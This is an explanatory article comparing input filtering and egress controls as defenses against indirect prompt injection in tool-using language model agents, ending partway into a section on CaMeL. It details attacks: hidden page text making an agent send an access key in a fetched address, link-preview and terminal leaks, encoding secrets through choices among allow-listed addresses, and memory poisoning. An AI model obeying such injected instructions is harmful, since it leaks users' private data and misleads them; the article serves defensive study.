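# Egress controls versus input filtering as defenses for tool-using language models

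## How an injected instruction becomes a data leak

Companies now connect language models to inboxes, files, browsers and databases so that users can ask for tasks in plain words. Anyone who can write a web page or send an email can put instructions in it, and a model that reads it for a user may follow them and send the user's private data to whoever wrote them. This transfer of private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration. Input filtering is meant to catch the planted instruction before the model acts on it. Egress controls restrict what data can leave and where it can go, without removing the instruction.

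### Tools and the shared context window

A language model by itself can only produce text. Developers extend it with tools, which are functions that do things like fetch a web page or search an inbox. A tool-using model, or agent, is the model together with the ordinary software that runs those functions. According to *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, "the model never runs anything on its own". It produces a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there, perhaps with another request. The loop normally ends when the model produces an answer instead of a request.

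So conventional software always runs between a model's request to open an address and the opening itself, and whoever runs that software can add a check there. For most tools, that is the application's developer. For web search and web fetching, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, and the developer usually learns of a call only after it is over, so a check before the address is opened has to be part of Anthropic's service.

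A model takes its input as text in a single context window, which holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, earlier messages and the text of any page a tool has fetched. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey of 78 papers, contrast this with conventional programs, which have isolated interfaces for different inputs. Agents typically put separators between the parts, but the separators are also text, and the model processes everything as one sequence, so text from an untrusted source can imitate text from a trusted one.

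### Direct and indirect injection

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" for this attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Riley Goodside had just shown that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task when the sentence to be translated contained an order to write something else. Warning the model about this in the prompt did not help. Willison took the name from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database executes them. Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never executes the data. Willison hoped for a similar solution for language models, but by April 2023 he had concluded that it was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture.

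Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published much the same judgment in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that a model only predicts the next token (a word fragment) and has no internal categories of "instruction" and "data". Training a model to prioritize some text over other text, or marking which text is data, adds the distinction on top of a technology that lacks it.

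Goodside's demonstration was a direct injection, in which the attacker is the person typing. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. The attacker needs no direct access to the system, and the harm falls on a user who did nothing unusual. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea and tested it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read whatever page the user had open. Invisible text on the page was enough to steer it. They also listed other routes: an email to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, a snippet that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chat, or a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one. Microsoft (2025) notes that a plain text file can carry an injection, as can images or audio if the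 model accepts them.

### One leak, step by step

Suppose a user has been working with an assistant on a customer project, and their conversation contains an access key to the company's database. The user then pastes a link and asks for a summary of the page.

The model emits a request to fetch the page, and the software fetches it. The page looks ordinary, but its description field, which browsers do not display, contains an instruction written for language models. The instruction is to open a second address with the access key in it, supposedly as a routine technical requirement. The software adds the page's text, including the description, to the context window, a few lines from the user's request. The model continues from all of this text and emits another fetch request, this time for an address on the attacker's server with the key at the end. When the software opens that address, it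 sends the key to the attacker. The server returns harmless content, and the model writes a decent summary, which the user reads without noticing the leak.

The address alone is enough to leak the key. A web request sends the full address to the website, and websites commonly log the addresses they receive (OpenAI, *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*, 2026), so the attacker only has to read the log. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested nearly this situation in a laboratory. They used a fixed request to summarize a page, put a secret in the context, and moved the injected instruction between the page's title, description, body and link text.

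The same data can leak without any tool call. If the model writes the address into its reply as the source of an image, the user's browser contacts the attacker's server to load the image. An ordinary link does the same once the user clicks it. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that Telegram and Slack fetch previews of links in messages, so the data can leak without a click as soon as the agent's answer arrives.

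### Five places for a check

A defender can interrupt this chain at five points.

| Point | Where the check sits | What it can inspect | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before the model | The fetched text, before the model acts on it | A classifier that rejects suspicious pages |
| 2 | In the model | The whole context window | Training to ignore instructions in fetched content |
| 3 | At the tool call | The tool's name and arguments, before the code runs | A rule on which addresses the agent may open |
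| 4 | At the program that displays the reply | The finished reply, with its links and images | A refusal to load images from unknown servers |
| 5 | At the network | Each outgoing connection, whichever program opened it | A firewall that permits only listed destinations |

An input-side defense is any measure meant to keep the model from receiving or obeying injected instructions, whether it works before the model or within it. Input filtering is the kind that classifies or cleans content before the model acts on it. Markers around untrusted text and warnings in the system prompt fall between these two points, because the developer adds them before the model runs but they work only if the model heeds them.

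In the example, a filter would have to recognize one sentence in a description field as an attack, which is easy enough if the sentence is crude. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, and that classifiers do not usually catch the fully developed ones. Deciding whether a businesslike email is malicious is about as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the context it would need.

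An egress control is a check, outside the model, on what data may leave and where it may go, through tool calls, rendered links and images, or the network. It covers the last three points and does not depend on spotting the instruction. In the example, a check at the tool call could detect that the user asked about one website and the agent is about to open an address on another. A check in the display program would be too late, because the key is gone before there is a reply to show. A network firewall could refuse the connection because nobody had approved that server.

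The network check can catch leaks that the check at the tool call misses, because a tool can do things that its arguments do not reveal. Willison describes a software package whose instructions tell a coding agent to run a helper program before the tests. The tool call looks routine and contains no secret, but the helper opens its own connection and sends out whatever data it finds. Only a control on that connection, or on the data the helper can read, would stop the leak.

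Some egress controls must recognize the secret in the outgoing data, for instance by searching an address for strings that look like a password. These payload-reading checks are typical of data-loss prevention (DLP) tools, which organizations use to detect and block sensitive data leaving their systems. A payload-blind check uses only the destination or origin of the data, not its content. The simplest is an allow-list, which permits listed destinations and refuses all others. Re-encoding the secret may get it past a payload-reading check but not past an allow-list. An attacker can get around an allow-list by finding a permitted destination that passes data on.

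Output filtering inspects only the model's reply text, so it is much narrower than an egress control, though the two are easily confused because both come after the model. In the example, the filter would see only a good summary of a web page, because the key went out in a tool call several steps earlier. It might catch the image variant, where the address is part of the reply. How much it misses depends on the system. In Lan and colleagues' tests on one small model, 95% of successful attacks left no sign in the reply.

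Research on defenses is spread unevenly over these points. Wang and colleagues sorted 41 papers on defenses by whether they act on text, inside the model, or on the agent's actions as it runs. By their count, the defenses in all 41 papers protect the agent's integrity, meaning that it keeps to its user's task, but those in only 17 also protect confidentiality. Those 17 include 15 of the 16 papers on the agent's actions and only two of the other 25. The category for actions is broader than egress control, since it includes designs that keep untrusted text away from the agent's planning. Even so, most defenses that act on text or inside the model protect secrets only indirectly, by keeping the agent on task.

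### The confused deputy, the lethal trifecta, and sources and sinks

Security engineers knew about the underlying weakness long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that had permission to write in its home directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

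A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority manages to misuse. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own license and the user's rights, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. The remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. With capabilities, the compiler would have written the debugging output using one supplied by the user, who had none for the billing records.

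The assistant in the example is a deputy of this kind. It can read the key and open network connections because the user may do both, and the page's author used that authority by writing a sentence. Hardy's remedy is harder to apply here. The compiler's code kept the statistics and the debugging output separate, but Lan and colleagues observe that an agent cannot reliably tell what its user intended from what the fetched page asks for. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable" deputy for this reason, and recommends relying more on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. David C also relays a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's text should keep only that party's privileges. Applied strictly, this rule would have protected the key, but it would also stop an assistant from reading a stranger's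 email and then looking up the answer in the user's files, which is a large part of what people want an assistant for.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave users a simpler test. An agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The assistant in the example has all three, and the fetch tool supplies two of them because it both brings in the page and sends out the key. Sometimes a single connector supplies all three. One for the code-hosting site GitHub could read private code, read public issues that anyone may file, and publish changes. Willison advises removing one of the three, which Meta's "Rule of Two" later turned into a design rule. He also advises against trusting products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

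Of the three, Willison (2026) considers outside communication by far the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful. This is the basic argument for egress controls. But even when outside communication is blocked, the injected instruction remains in the context window and can still distort the summary or trigger a harmful action inside the system. In its description of Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing requests, OpenAI acknowledges that injected instructions can still affect the accuracy of answers.

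In OpenAI's usage, a source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is an action that becomes dangerous under that influence. Here the page's description field is the source and the fetch request is the sink. The trifecta is a test of the whole agent, while sources and sinks let an engineer go through the agent's actions one at a time and ask which untrusted text could have shaped each of them. Software can partly automate this with taint tracking, which labels data by where it came from and carries the label to every value derived from it. A fetch request whose address derives from a stranger's page would then be marked as untrusted when it is checked, even if it looked harmless.

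### Which checks hold

Recent results make the choice between the two families of defenses less obvious. In August 2026, Willison reported on an evaluation that Anthropic had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It consisted of 720 injection attempts, built on 72 scenarios, against three Claude models in the coding tool Claude Code. None succeeded, which, if the attempts were independent, is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The models also ran in a mode where software, instead of the user, blocks actions it classifies as harmful, so the result reflects both the models and that check. Less than a month earlier, Willison had described a successful attack on the ordinary Claude chat product, in which the model followed injected instructions and leaked data through a gap in the egress control, the rules on which addresses it may open.

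The usual measure of a defense is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal within a stated number of tries. A low rate means little if the attacks were fixed in advance. A harder test uses an adaptive attacker, who knows or probes the defense and revises the attack accordingly. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completes with the defense switched on. Blocking all outside contact would prevent leaks but leave the agent of little use. Adding a second defense may help a great deal or hardly at all. If a filter and an egress control each miss one attack in ten, together they let through one in a hundred when their failures are unrelated, but one in ten when they miss the same attacks.

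## What each kind of check can guarantee in theory

An input filter has to classify text by what it is meant to do, while an egress control can often allow or block outbound traffic based on its destination alone. Most of the theoretical case for egress controls rests on this difference. The same difference limits them, because a rule about destinations does not prevent harm inside the system.

### The case against relying on a filter

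The case against relying on input filtering is that attackers can word an instruction in endless ways and choose the wording after the defense is in place, and that the same words can be an attack or an honest request depending on facts the filter does not have.

David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack. That is true, but it is a weaker argument against trained classifiers, which are supposed to generalize from examples. Spam has no fixed wording either, and spam filters are still useful. Injections on the open web have also been fairly repetitive so far. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports about 15,400 confirmed injections, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The search used 3,963 known phrases, though, so the count would miss attacks in unfamiliar words.

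How well real classifiers generalize has to be measured, and the results are mixed. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen detectors on three benchmarks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in a benchmark that had supplied part of its training data, but only 2% in another. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on simulated agent tasks, caught 82% and 100% on two benchmarks of that kind, but only 38% on the one where PIGuard did well. Liu's explanation is that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training data. A company choosing a detector cannot know which form an attacker will use.

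Those figures are also optimistic because the attacks were fixed in advance, and revising an attack can make it much more likely to succeed. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave an email assistant tasks that did not authorize it to send anything, and had a second model write emails to make it send a message anyway. When the second model could revise its email up to 15 times in each of three runs, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. These attacks targeted the assistant's own judgment, but repeated attempts also help against a filter. If a filter misses 1% of attempts, independently of one another, an attacker who makes 69 attempts has an even chance that at least one gets through. The attacker can practice on a downloaded copy of an open detector or through their own account on the same product,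 so the victim may never notice this practice.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a mathematical limit that also applies to filters nobody has built yet. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open. Ball and colleagues construct a language model that opens these puzzles and follows the instructions inside, and they hide the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from harmless ones. Filters usually are much faster, since few companies would pay to run a second large model on every document. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, and they focus more on harmful requests from users than on injected web pages. The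 result therefore rules out a general guarantee for filters much faster than the model, but it gives no estimate of how often a real filter will fail.

Dependence on context is harder to fix because the missing information is not in the text. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) give the example of a document with an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. That instruction is a legitimate command if the user has told the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but it is only content to report if the user wants a summary. A filter that checks only the document cannot distinguish between these cases.

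Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had authority to act or made an ordinary request. Two classifiers from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 on AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random attack above a random harmless text. Guessing scores 0.5. The test is a little unfair to the classifiers because they were trained to spot cruder attacks, but attackers can still send emails like these. OpenAI's comparison of detecting attacks to detecting a lie fits these emails well. One such email, which falsely told ChatGPT that it had full authorization to process employee profiles, worked in half of the tests that outside researchers ran in 2025.

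Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a short proof that an agent can't avoid errors when an attack and an honest request come with the same evidence. Suppose a department head really approved a travel refund in one situation and an attacker made up the approval in another, but the agent sees exactly the same evidence in both. Whatever rule the agent uses, it must act with the same probability *p* in both situations. It carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the honest request with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates add up to 1. A cryptographic signature or a question to the user can distinguish the two situations, but each method can verify only some claims. The proof does not establish how often such pairs occur.

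The proof applies to filters and to any other check that has to decide from the same evidence, including an egress control. An allow-list sets *p* to zero for every destination not on the list, so it also blocks some honest requests.

Giving the filter more context helps somewhat. Liu showed two general-purpose models the user's request along with each tool output, and the models caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks, a respectable result but below the best specialized detectors. A small detector called Sheltron got worse on one benchmark when it received the user's request, falling from 20% to 9%, though its documentation does not describe that use. A filter must be a fairly capable language model to use context well, which makes it expensive to run and gives an attacker a second model to try to fool.

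### What an imperfect filter is worth

A filter can be worth having without any guarantee because it raises the number of attempts an attacker needs. Google, which searched a public archive of web pages for injections, notes that attackers tend to weigh costs against benefits. If an attack works one time in ten, the attacker needs about ten attempts for each success. A filter that stops 99% of attempts raises that to about a thousand. Each failure also gives the defender a chance to notice, and David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers will probably have to hone their attacks. These benefits are large against someone who must write a tailored email to a company that watches its logs, but much smaller against someone who hides one sentence on a page that thousands of agents will read, because the extra attempts take no extra work.

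A filter that removes an instruction prevents everything the instruction would have caused, including harm in which no data leaves the system, which no egress control can prevent.

An input filter that catches nearly every attack can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents read 1,000,000 documents, of which 10 are malicious. The filter detects 99% of the malicious documents and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It catches about 10 attacks (0.99 × 10 = 9.9) and raises about 5,000 false alarms (0.005 × 999,990), so only about one alarm in 500 is real. Detecting every attack would barely change that ratio. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

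Ten in a million is a reasonable figure for the public web. Khodayari and colleagues found confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, about 8 per million, and many of these came from site owners trying to protect their content or detect bots. The share could be far higher in the inbox of an executive whom someone is targeting, which would make an alarm there more likely to be correct.

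The base-rate fallacy is overlooking how rare the thing you are looking for is. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that detects break-ins. Suppose a system logs 1,000,000 records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. A detector that never misses and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 still produces one false alarm for every two real ones. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such systems more than missed attacks do, and expected the security officer to learn to ignore the alarms.

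Often no security officer reviews what an agent's filter flags. If software drops every flagged document, the company in the illustration loses half a percent of its documents. It might well accept that loss, but the share of tasks affected is larger because an agent usually reads several documents per task. At 20 documents per task, with independent errors, about 9.5% of tasks would lose at least one. Liu measured this effect directly. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of the harmless tool outputs in one benchmark, enough to block 69% of the tasks, and PIGuard flagged even a plain confirmation that a password had changed. By contrast, the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of 1,872 harmless outputs at its default setting. If those outputs were independent, this result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 0.16%, or 1,600 false alarms in the illustration.

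False alarms also affect some users more than others, and a security team would find an input filter especially obstructive. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that trained detectors gave near-certain injection scores to harmless texts with security vocabulary. Google's scan had the same problem, because most of the text it matched came from research papers, blog posts and articles about prompt injection.

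Google dealt with this by filtering in stages. It searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the matches, and then used human review. In the illustration, a slower second model would read about 5,000 documents instead of a million, and if it cleared 99% of the false alarms, only 50 would remain. It would not recover any attack that the first stage missed.

### The case for egress control

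Supporters of egress control argue that a system has a limited number of ways to send data out, so a defender can list and guard each one. They also argue that a deterministic check gives the same answer for the same output, even if an attacker has manipulated the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a filter that compared each reply with a fixed set of known secrets. Nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks, while every other defense in the comparison eventually failed. The filter only had to check for a finite number of secrets, whereas the possible wordings of an attack are unlimited.

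That filter read only the reply, so a secret could still have left in a tool call. A string comparison can also miss a secret that has been re-encoded, and it cannot protect a fact that nobody put on the list. Checks that try to judge the meaning of the output have limits too. Ball and colleagues also construct cases in which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful outputs from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. An allow-list avoids this limit because it never judges the content. The theoretical advantage of egress control therefore belongs mainly to checks that don't read the payload, because those that do share some of the weaknesses of input filters.

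A payload-blind check still works only if the defender knows the sinks, and some are hard to foresee. Chang and colleagues describe an attack in which a command-line assistant read a spreadsheet with an instruction in one cell. The model wrote other customers' details into its answer as a control sequence, without calling a tool to send them. When the macOS Terminal displayed the answer, it interpreted the sequence and made a network lookup that contained the details. The link previews that PromptArmor describes are similar because the messaging app that makes the request is outside the agent's system. A default-deny firewall reduces the problem because its owner needs to list only allowed destinations, not sinks. But it protects only the machines behind it, and it has to cover name lookups as well as ordinary connections.

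The check must also be present on every path, and its rule must be strict. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that OpenAI's early check on addresses was missing from its macOS and iOS apps. In the attack on Claude that Willison described in July 2026, the check ran correctly and no wording changed how its rule worked, but the rule was too permissive. It blocked addresses that the model had put together itself but allowed links on pages the model had already fetched, so the attacker's site supplied a series of links for the model to choose from. The user's name, home city and employer leaked this way before Anthropic stopped allowing such links.

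How long the list must be depends on the agent's task. An agent that files expense reports may need five destinations, while a research assistant needs most of the web. OpenAI notes that strict lists lead to frequent warnings, which train people to click through them, and that many trusted sites redirect visitors to other addresses. It chose to check whether a crawler had already recorded the exact address, rather than whether the site was trusted.

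### How much a permitted request can carry

Even a complete and correct allow-list leaves a channel open, because the choice among permitted requests can convey information. Butler Lampson described the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), where a customer runs another person's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to that person. An agent that has accepted an attacker's instructions is in much the same position as that program.

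Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places, such as files, that the program can write to and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the owner is entitled to receive, such as the bill, where the program can encode data in the amount charged. Covert channels are effects not intended for communication, such as the program's load on the system, which another program can measure. For an agent, a shared document can be a storage channel, a permitted web request can be a legitimate channel, and the timing of requests can be a covert channel.

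Total isolation, in which the program calls no other program, would solve the problem, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical. Restricting the form of the bill would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and eliminating it would require stronger measures. A list of exact permitted addresses works like a restricted bill. The agent can no longer write the secret into an address, but its choice of which address to open can still leak information.

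Suppose an attacker can see requests to *N* permitted addresses, such as pages on the attacker's own website that a crawler has already indexed. Each request picks one of the *N* addresses, so it can leak up to log₂(*N*) bits. With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, that is 5.17 bits, or exactly one character. A 20-character secret drawn from those 36 symbols contains 20 × 5.17 = 103.4 bits and takes 20 requests to leak. Embrace The Red notes that many blogs already have 36 indexed pages and that an attacker could use a vocabulary of thousands.

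| Addresses the attacker can observe | Bits per request, at most | Requests for a 20-character secret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 104 |
| 36 | 5.17 | 20 |
| 1,296 | 10.34 | 10 |
| 46,656 | 15.51 | 7 |

The amount of data an attacker can leak depends more on the number of requests than on the length of the allow-list. Doubling the list adds only one bit per request, while doubling the number of requests doubles the total. It therefore helps to limit requests as well, though an allow-list makes the attack harder even without a limit. If the agent could write any address, a single request with 20 free characters would carry the whole secret.

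Embrace The Red also suggests banning the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. If the order of arrival carries no information, the attacker learns only which of the 36 addresses the agent opened. There are 2³⁶ possible sets, so a session carries at most 36 bits, and the 20-character secret would need at least three sessions. If the attacker can recover the order, the cap rises to about 140 bits and the whole secret fits into one session again. Embrace The Red mentions that requests may arrive out of order, which helps the defender, but the model could presumably preserve the order by pausing between requests. The cap also grows with the number of addresses, so an attacker with 104 indexed pages could fit the secret into one session without using the order.

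Timing can carry more data through a covert channel. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in his 1975 reply to Lampson that systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to impose an unreasonable performance penalty. Lampson had already named a less demanding alternative, accepting some leakage and limiting its rate, which is a realistic goal for an egress control on an agent that must use the web. Whether the limit is low enough depends on the secret. Leaking an access key through twenty requests might look odd in a log, but whether a merger will go ahead is one bit, which an agent can reveal by requesting one of two ordinary pages.

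### Harm without exfiltration

An injected instruction can do a lot of damage without sending private data anywhere. Google found websites with hidden commands telling agents to delete all the files on their users' machines. Google thought these simple attacks were unlikely to succeed, but a check on outgoing data would not have stopped them.

Chang and colleagues point out that a payment the user asked for can still go to the wrong account if an injected instruction changes only the recipient. A list of approved payees would block a payment to a stranger's account, but not a payment to an approved supplier for the wrong amount or for an invoice that nobody asked the agent to pay.

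An injected instruction can make a model give a false answer without any action beyond the reply. In another example from Chang and colleagues, an invoice for $500 contains an instruction to report a total of $50. The summary goes to the user, its intended recipient, so an egress control has no basis for blocking it. Milder versions already exist on the web, where Khodayari and colleagues counted about 1,500 prompts meant to improve someone's reputation with AI systems.

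An attack that poisons an assistant's memory can outlast the conversation in which it happens. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a document about Albert Einstein made the assistant summarize it and then ask the user whether it had been helpful. If the user answered yes or no, the assistant stored a malicious instruction that influenced later conversations. Deleting the document afterwards would not have helped, and the stored instruction could later enter the context as if it came from a trusted source. An egress control might still catch a leak that the memory caused weeks later, but it would not catch bad advice that the memory caused.

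Lampson noted that a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong outputs, while a program that leaks data usually leaves no sign. This is a reason to put the firmest controls on leaks, although a wrong output, such as an incorrect invoice total, is evidence only if someone checks it.

Input filters can in principle stop all of these harms, but detectors vary widely in which ones they recognize. On one benchmark, Liu found that Sheltron caught 87% of the injections that changed the answer to the user's own question, while a general-purpose model acting as a judge caught 1%. Nearly every detector missed most of the injections that contained instructions for an unrelated task. Other deterministic limits can cover part of the gap. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service clerk who can issue refunds and will inevitably be deceived by some callers. The clerk's employer uses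 software to cap refunds, which limits the loss even when nobody recognizes the lie.

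## Lessons from data-loss prevention and information-flow control

Long before language models could send email, companies tried to keep confidential data from leaving, mostly by searching outgoing data for secrets. Since the 1970s, researchers have worked on a stricter method, which labels data when it enters a system and limits what the system may do with anything derived from it. Some of the strongest defenses against prompt injection now build on this labeling. Searching for secrets works less well against an agent than against a careless employee.

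### How data-loss prevention finds a leak

DLP software checks data at several points. On a laptop, it can examine a file before an employee copies it to a USB drive. At the mail gateway, it scans messages and attachments, and on the network, it inspects uploads to websites. Organizations also use it to search servers and cloud storage for sensitive files stored in the wrong place.

*TIDF-DLPM* (2022) distinguishes between analyzing context and analyzing content. Context includes the sender, receiver, time, format and size of a transfer. A rule against sending spreadsheets to personal email addresses uses only context, so it works even if nobody knows what a spreadsheet contains. Content analysis reads the data itself and is the more common approach in data-loss prevention, according to *A Holistic View on Data Protection for Sharing, Communicating, and Computing Environments* (2022).

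The simplest way to recognize a secret is by its format. A regular expression can describe sixteen digits in groups of four, which covers most payment cards without a list of real card numbers. Order numbers can have the same format, though, and *A Holistic View on Data Protection* reports that such rules raise many false alarms and offer limited protection. A checksum helps with cards because the last digit depends on the others, so nine in ten random numbers fail the test. A merger plan has no fixed format, so no similar check exists for it.

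Exact matching compares outgoing data with records the company holds, such as customers' account numbers. False alarms are rare for long numbers but would be constant for common surnames. The software can also match whole files by storing a hash of each one, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, so this method catches only exact copies.

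Document fingerprinting can detect confidential text even after some editing. *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (2013) describes how the software indexes an organization's confidential documents, then extracts a fingerprint from each outgoing document and compares it with the index. A common kind of fingerprint consists of hashes of short, overlapping pieces of text. A 20-word sentence contains 16 overlapping five-word pieces, so pasting only the first ten words still produces six matches. But replacing every fifth word, four words in all, leaves no matches. *Root causes, ongoing difficulties, proactive prevention techniques, and emerging trends* (2023) describes a fingerprint by Shapira and colleagues that is more robust to rephrasing because it keeps only the essential confidential content. Translating the text into another language would presumably still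 evade detection.

Passwords and access keys often have no fixed format, so some tools look for strings that seem random. They compute a string's entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each character's share of the string. The word "password" scores 2.75 bits per character, while a key of 20 different characters scores 4.32. File identifiers and compressed data also score high, which causes false alarms. If an attacker splits the key into pieces of four characters, no piece can score above 2.

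Encoding, splitting and paraphrasing defeat different checks because each check compares the outgoing data with some expected form, and the sender can change the form while keeping the information.

### What changes when an agent sends the data

Data-loss prevention works best against accidents, because an employee who attaches the wrong file has no reason to disguise it. A thief has a reason, but disguising a long document takes time and some skill. An agent following an injected instruction can translate, summarize or re-encode the document within seconds, so the attacker can disguise it with almost no effort.

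Much of what people use agents for is also rephrasing. Suppose an agent summarizes a confidential report for a colleague, and an injected instruction makes it send the same summary to a competitor. A fingerprint good enough to recognize the summary would flag both messages. Because their text is identical, a system can tell which one is a leak only by checking the recipient.

Some warning signs become less useful too. An employee who contacts hundreds of websites in an hour looks suspicious, but a research agent may do that during normal work, using the same channel a leak would use.

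The parts of DLP that carry over best, mainly rules about destinations, don't depend on wording. Exact matching is still worth having for keys and passwords, since it takes little compute and catches attackers who don't re-encode them. Some DLP systems also tag files that contain confidential data so that they don't have to recognize the data later, but the tag is of little use once a model has read the file and written a new one. Information-flow control addresses this by copying the tag to everything the model writes after reading the file.

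### Labels, permitted flows and exceptions

In information-flow control, data carries labels, taint tracking propagates them as the data is processed, and a policy specifies which labels are allowed for each action. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) apply this method to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, using two kinds of label.

A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text derived from both. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. A language model may use any part of its context window, so by default its output gets the combined label of everything in the window.

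The confidentiality label supports a rule that the agent may send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The integrity label supports a rule that the agent may take a consequential action, such as paying a bill, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. The confidentiality rule alone does not stop an injection from triggering a message, but it limits who can receive private data in that message.

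Combining labels can only make them stricter, so an agent that reads enough material may end up unable to send anything. Practical systems therefore allow exceptions. Declassification relaxes a confidentiality label, for instance when a company publishes its results. Endorsement marks untrusted data as trusted, perhaps after a person has checked it.

The strictest goal in this field is noninterference, which means that changing the secret data would change nothing an outsider can observe. This would prevent an agent even from revealing a decision through which of two ordinary pages it opens. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for agents, because an agent could use hardly any publicly visible tools after reading something secret. They instead prove a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which stops the agent from copying secret data into a public place but lets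 an outsider learn something from which tools it calls. They also don't model timing. The guarantee therefore covers a key leaked in a web address, but not every covert channel.

### One email task through a labeled system

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize three emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. Two of the emails are from a colleague who copied the manager. The third is from a stranger and contains an instruction to forward the colleague's emails to the stranger's address.

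The software labels the user's request as trusted and the text of all three emails as untrusted. It takes each email's permitted readers from the address lines. The user, the colleague and the manager may read the first two emails, while only the user and the stranger may read the third.

In the simplest design, the emails go into the model's context window. The window becomes untrusted, and only the user is permitted to read everything in it. If the model obeys the stranger and tries to forward the emails, both rules block the call. But they also block the task itself, which is sending the summary to the manager, because the model wrote the summary in an untrusted context and the manager never received the stranger's email.

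A better design keeps the emails away from the planning model. Willison proposed this design in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern. The software stores the emails in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model calls a second, quarantined model, which has no tools, to summarize the emails, and the software stores the summary in another variable. The planning model then outputs a request to send that variable's contents to the manager.

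The decision to send and the choice of recipient now come only from the user's request, so they are trusted even though the summary is not. A policy can therefore let the user share the summary with the manager, which is declassification in a trusted context. The quarantined model may well have followed the stranger's instructions, but it cannot send anything. As Costa and colleagues acknowledge, it can still return a misleading or empty summary. Preventing that would require a policy that also rejects untrusted message text.

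### CaMeL: a plan the attacker cannot rewrite

Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL expresses the separation as a small program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), who built an extension called *CaMeLoT*, illustrate this with a request to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a meeting time.

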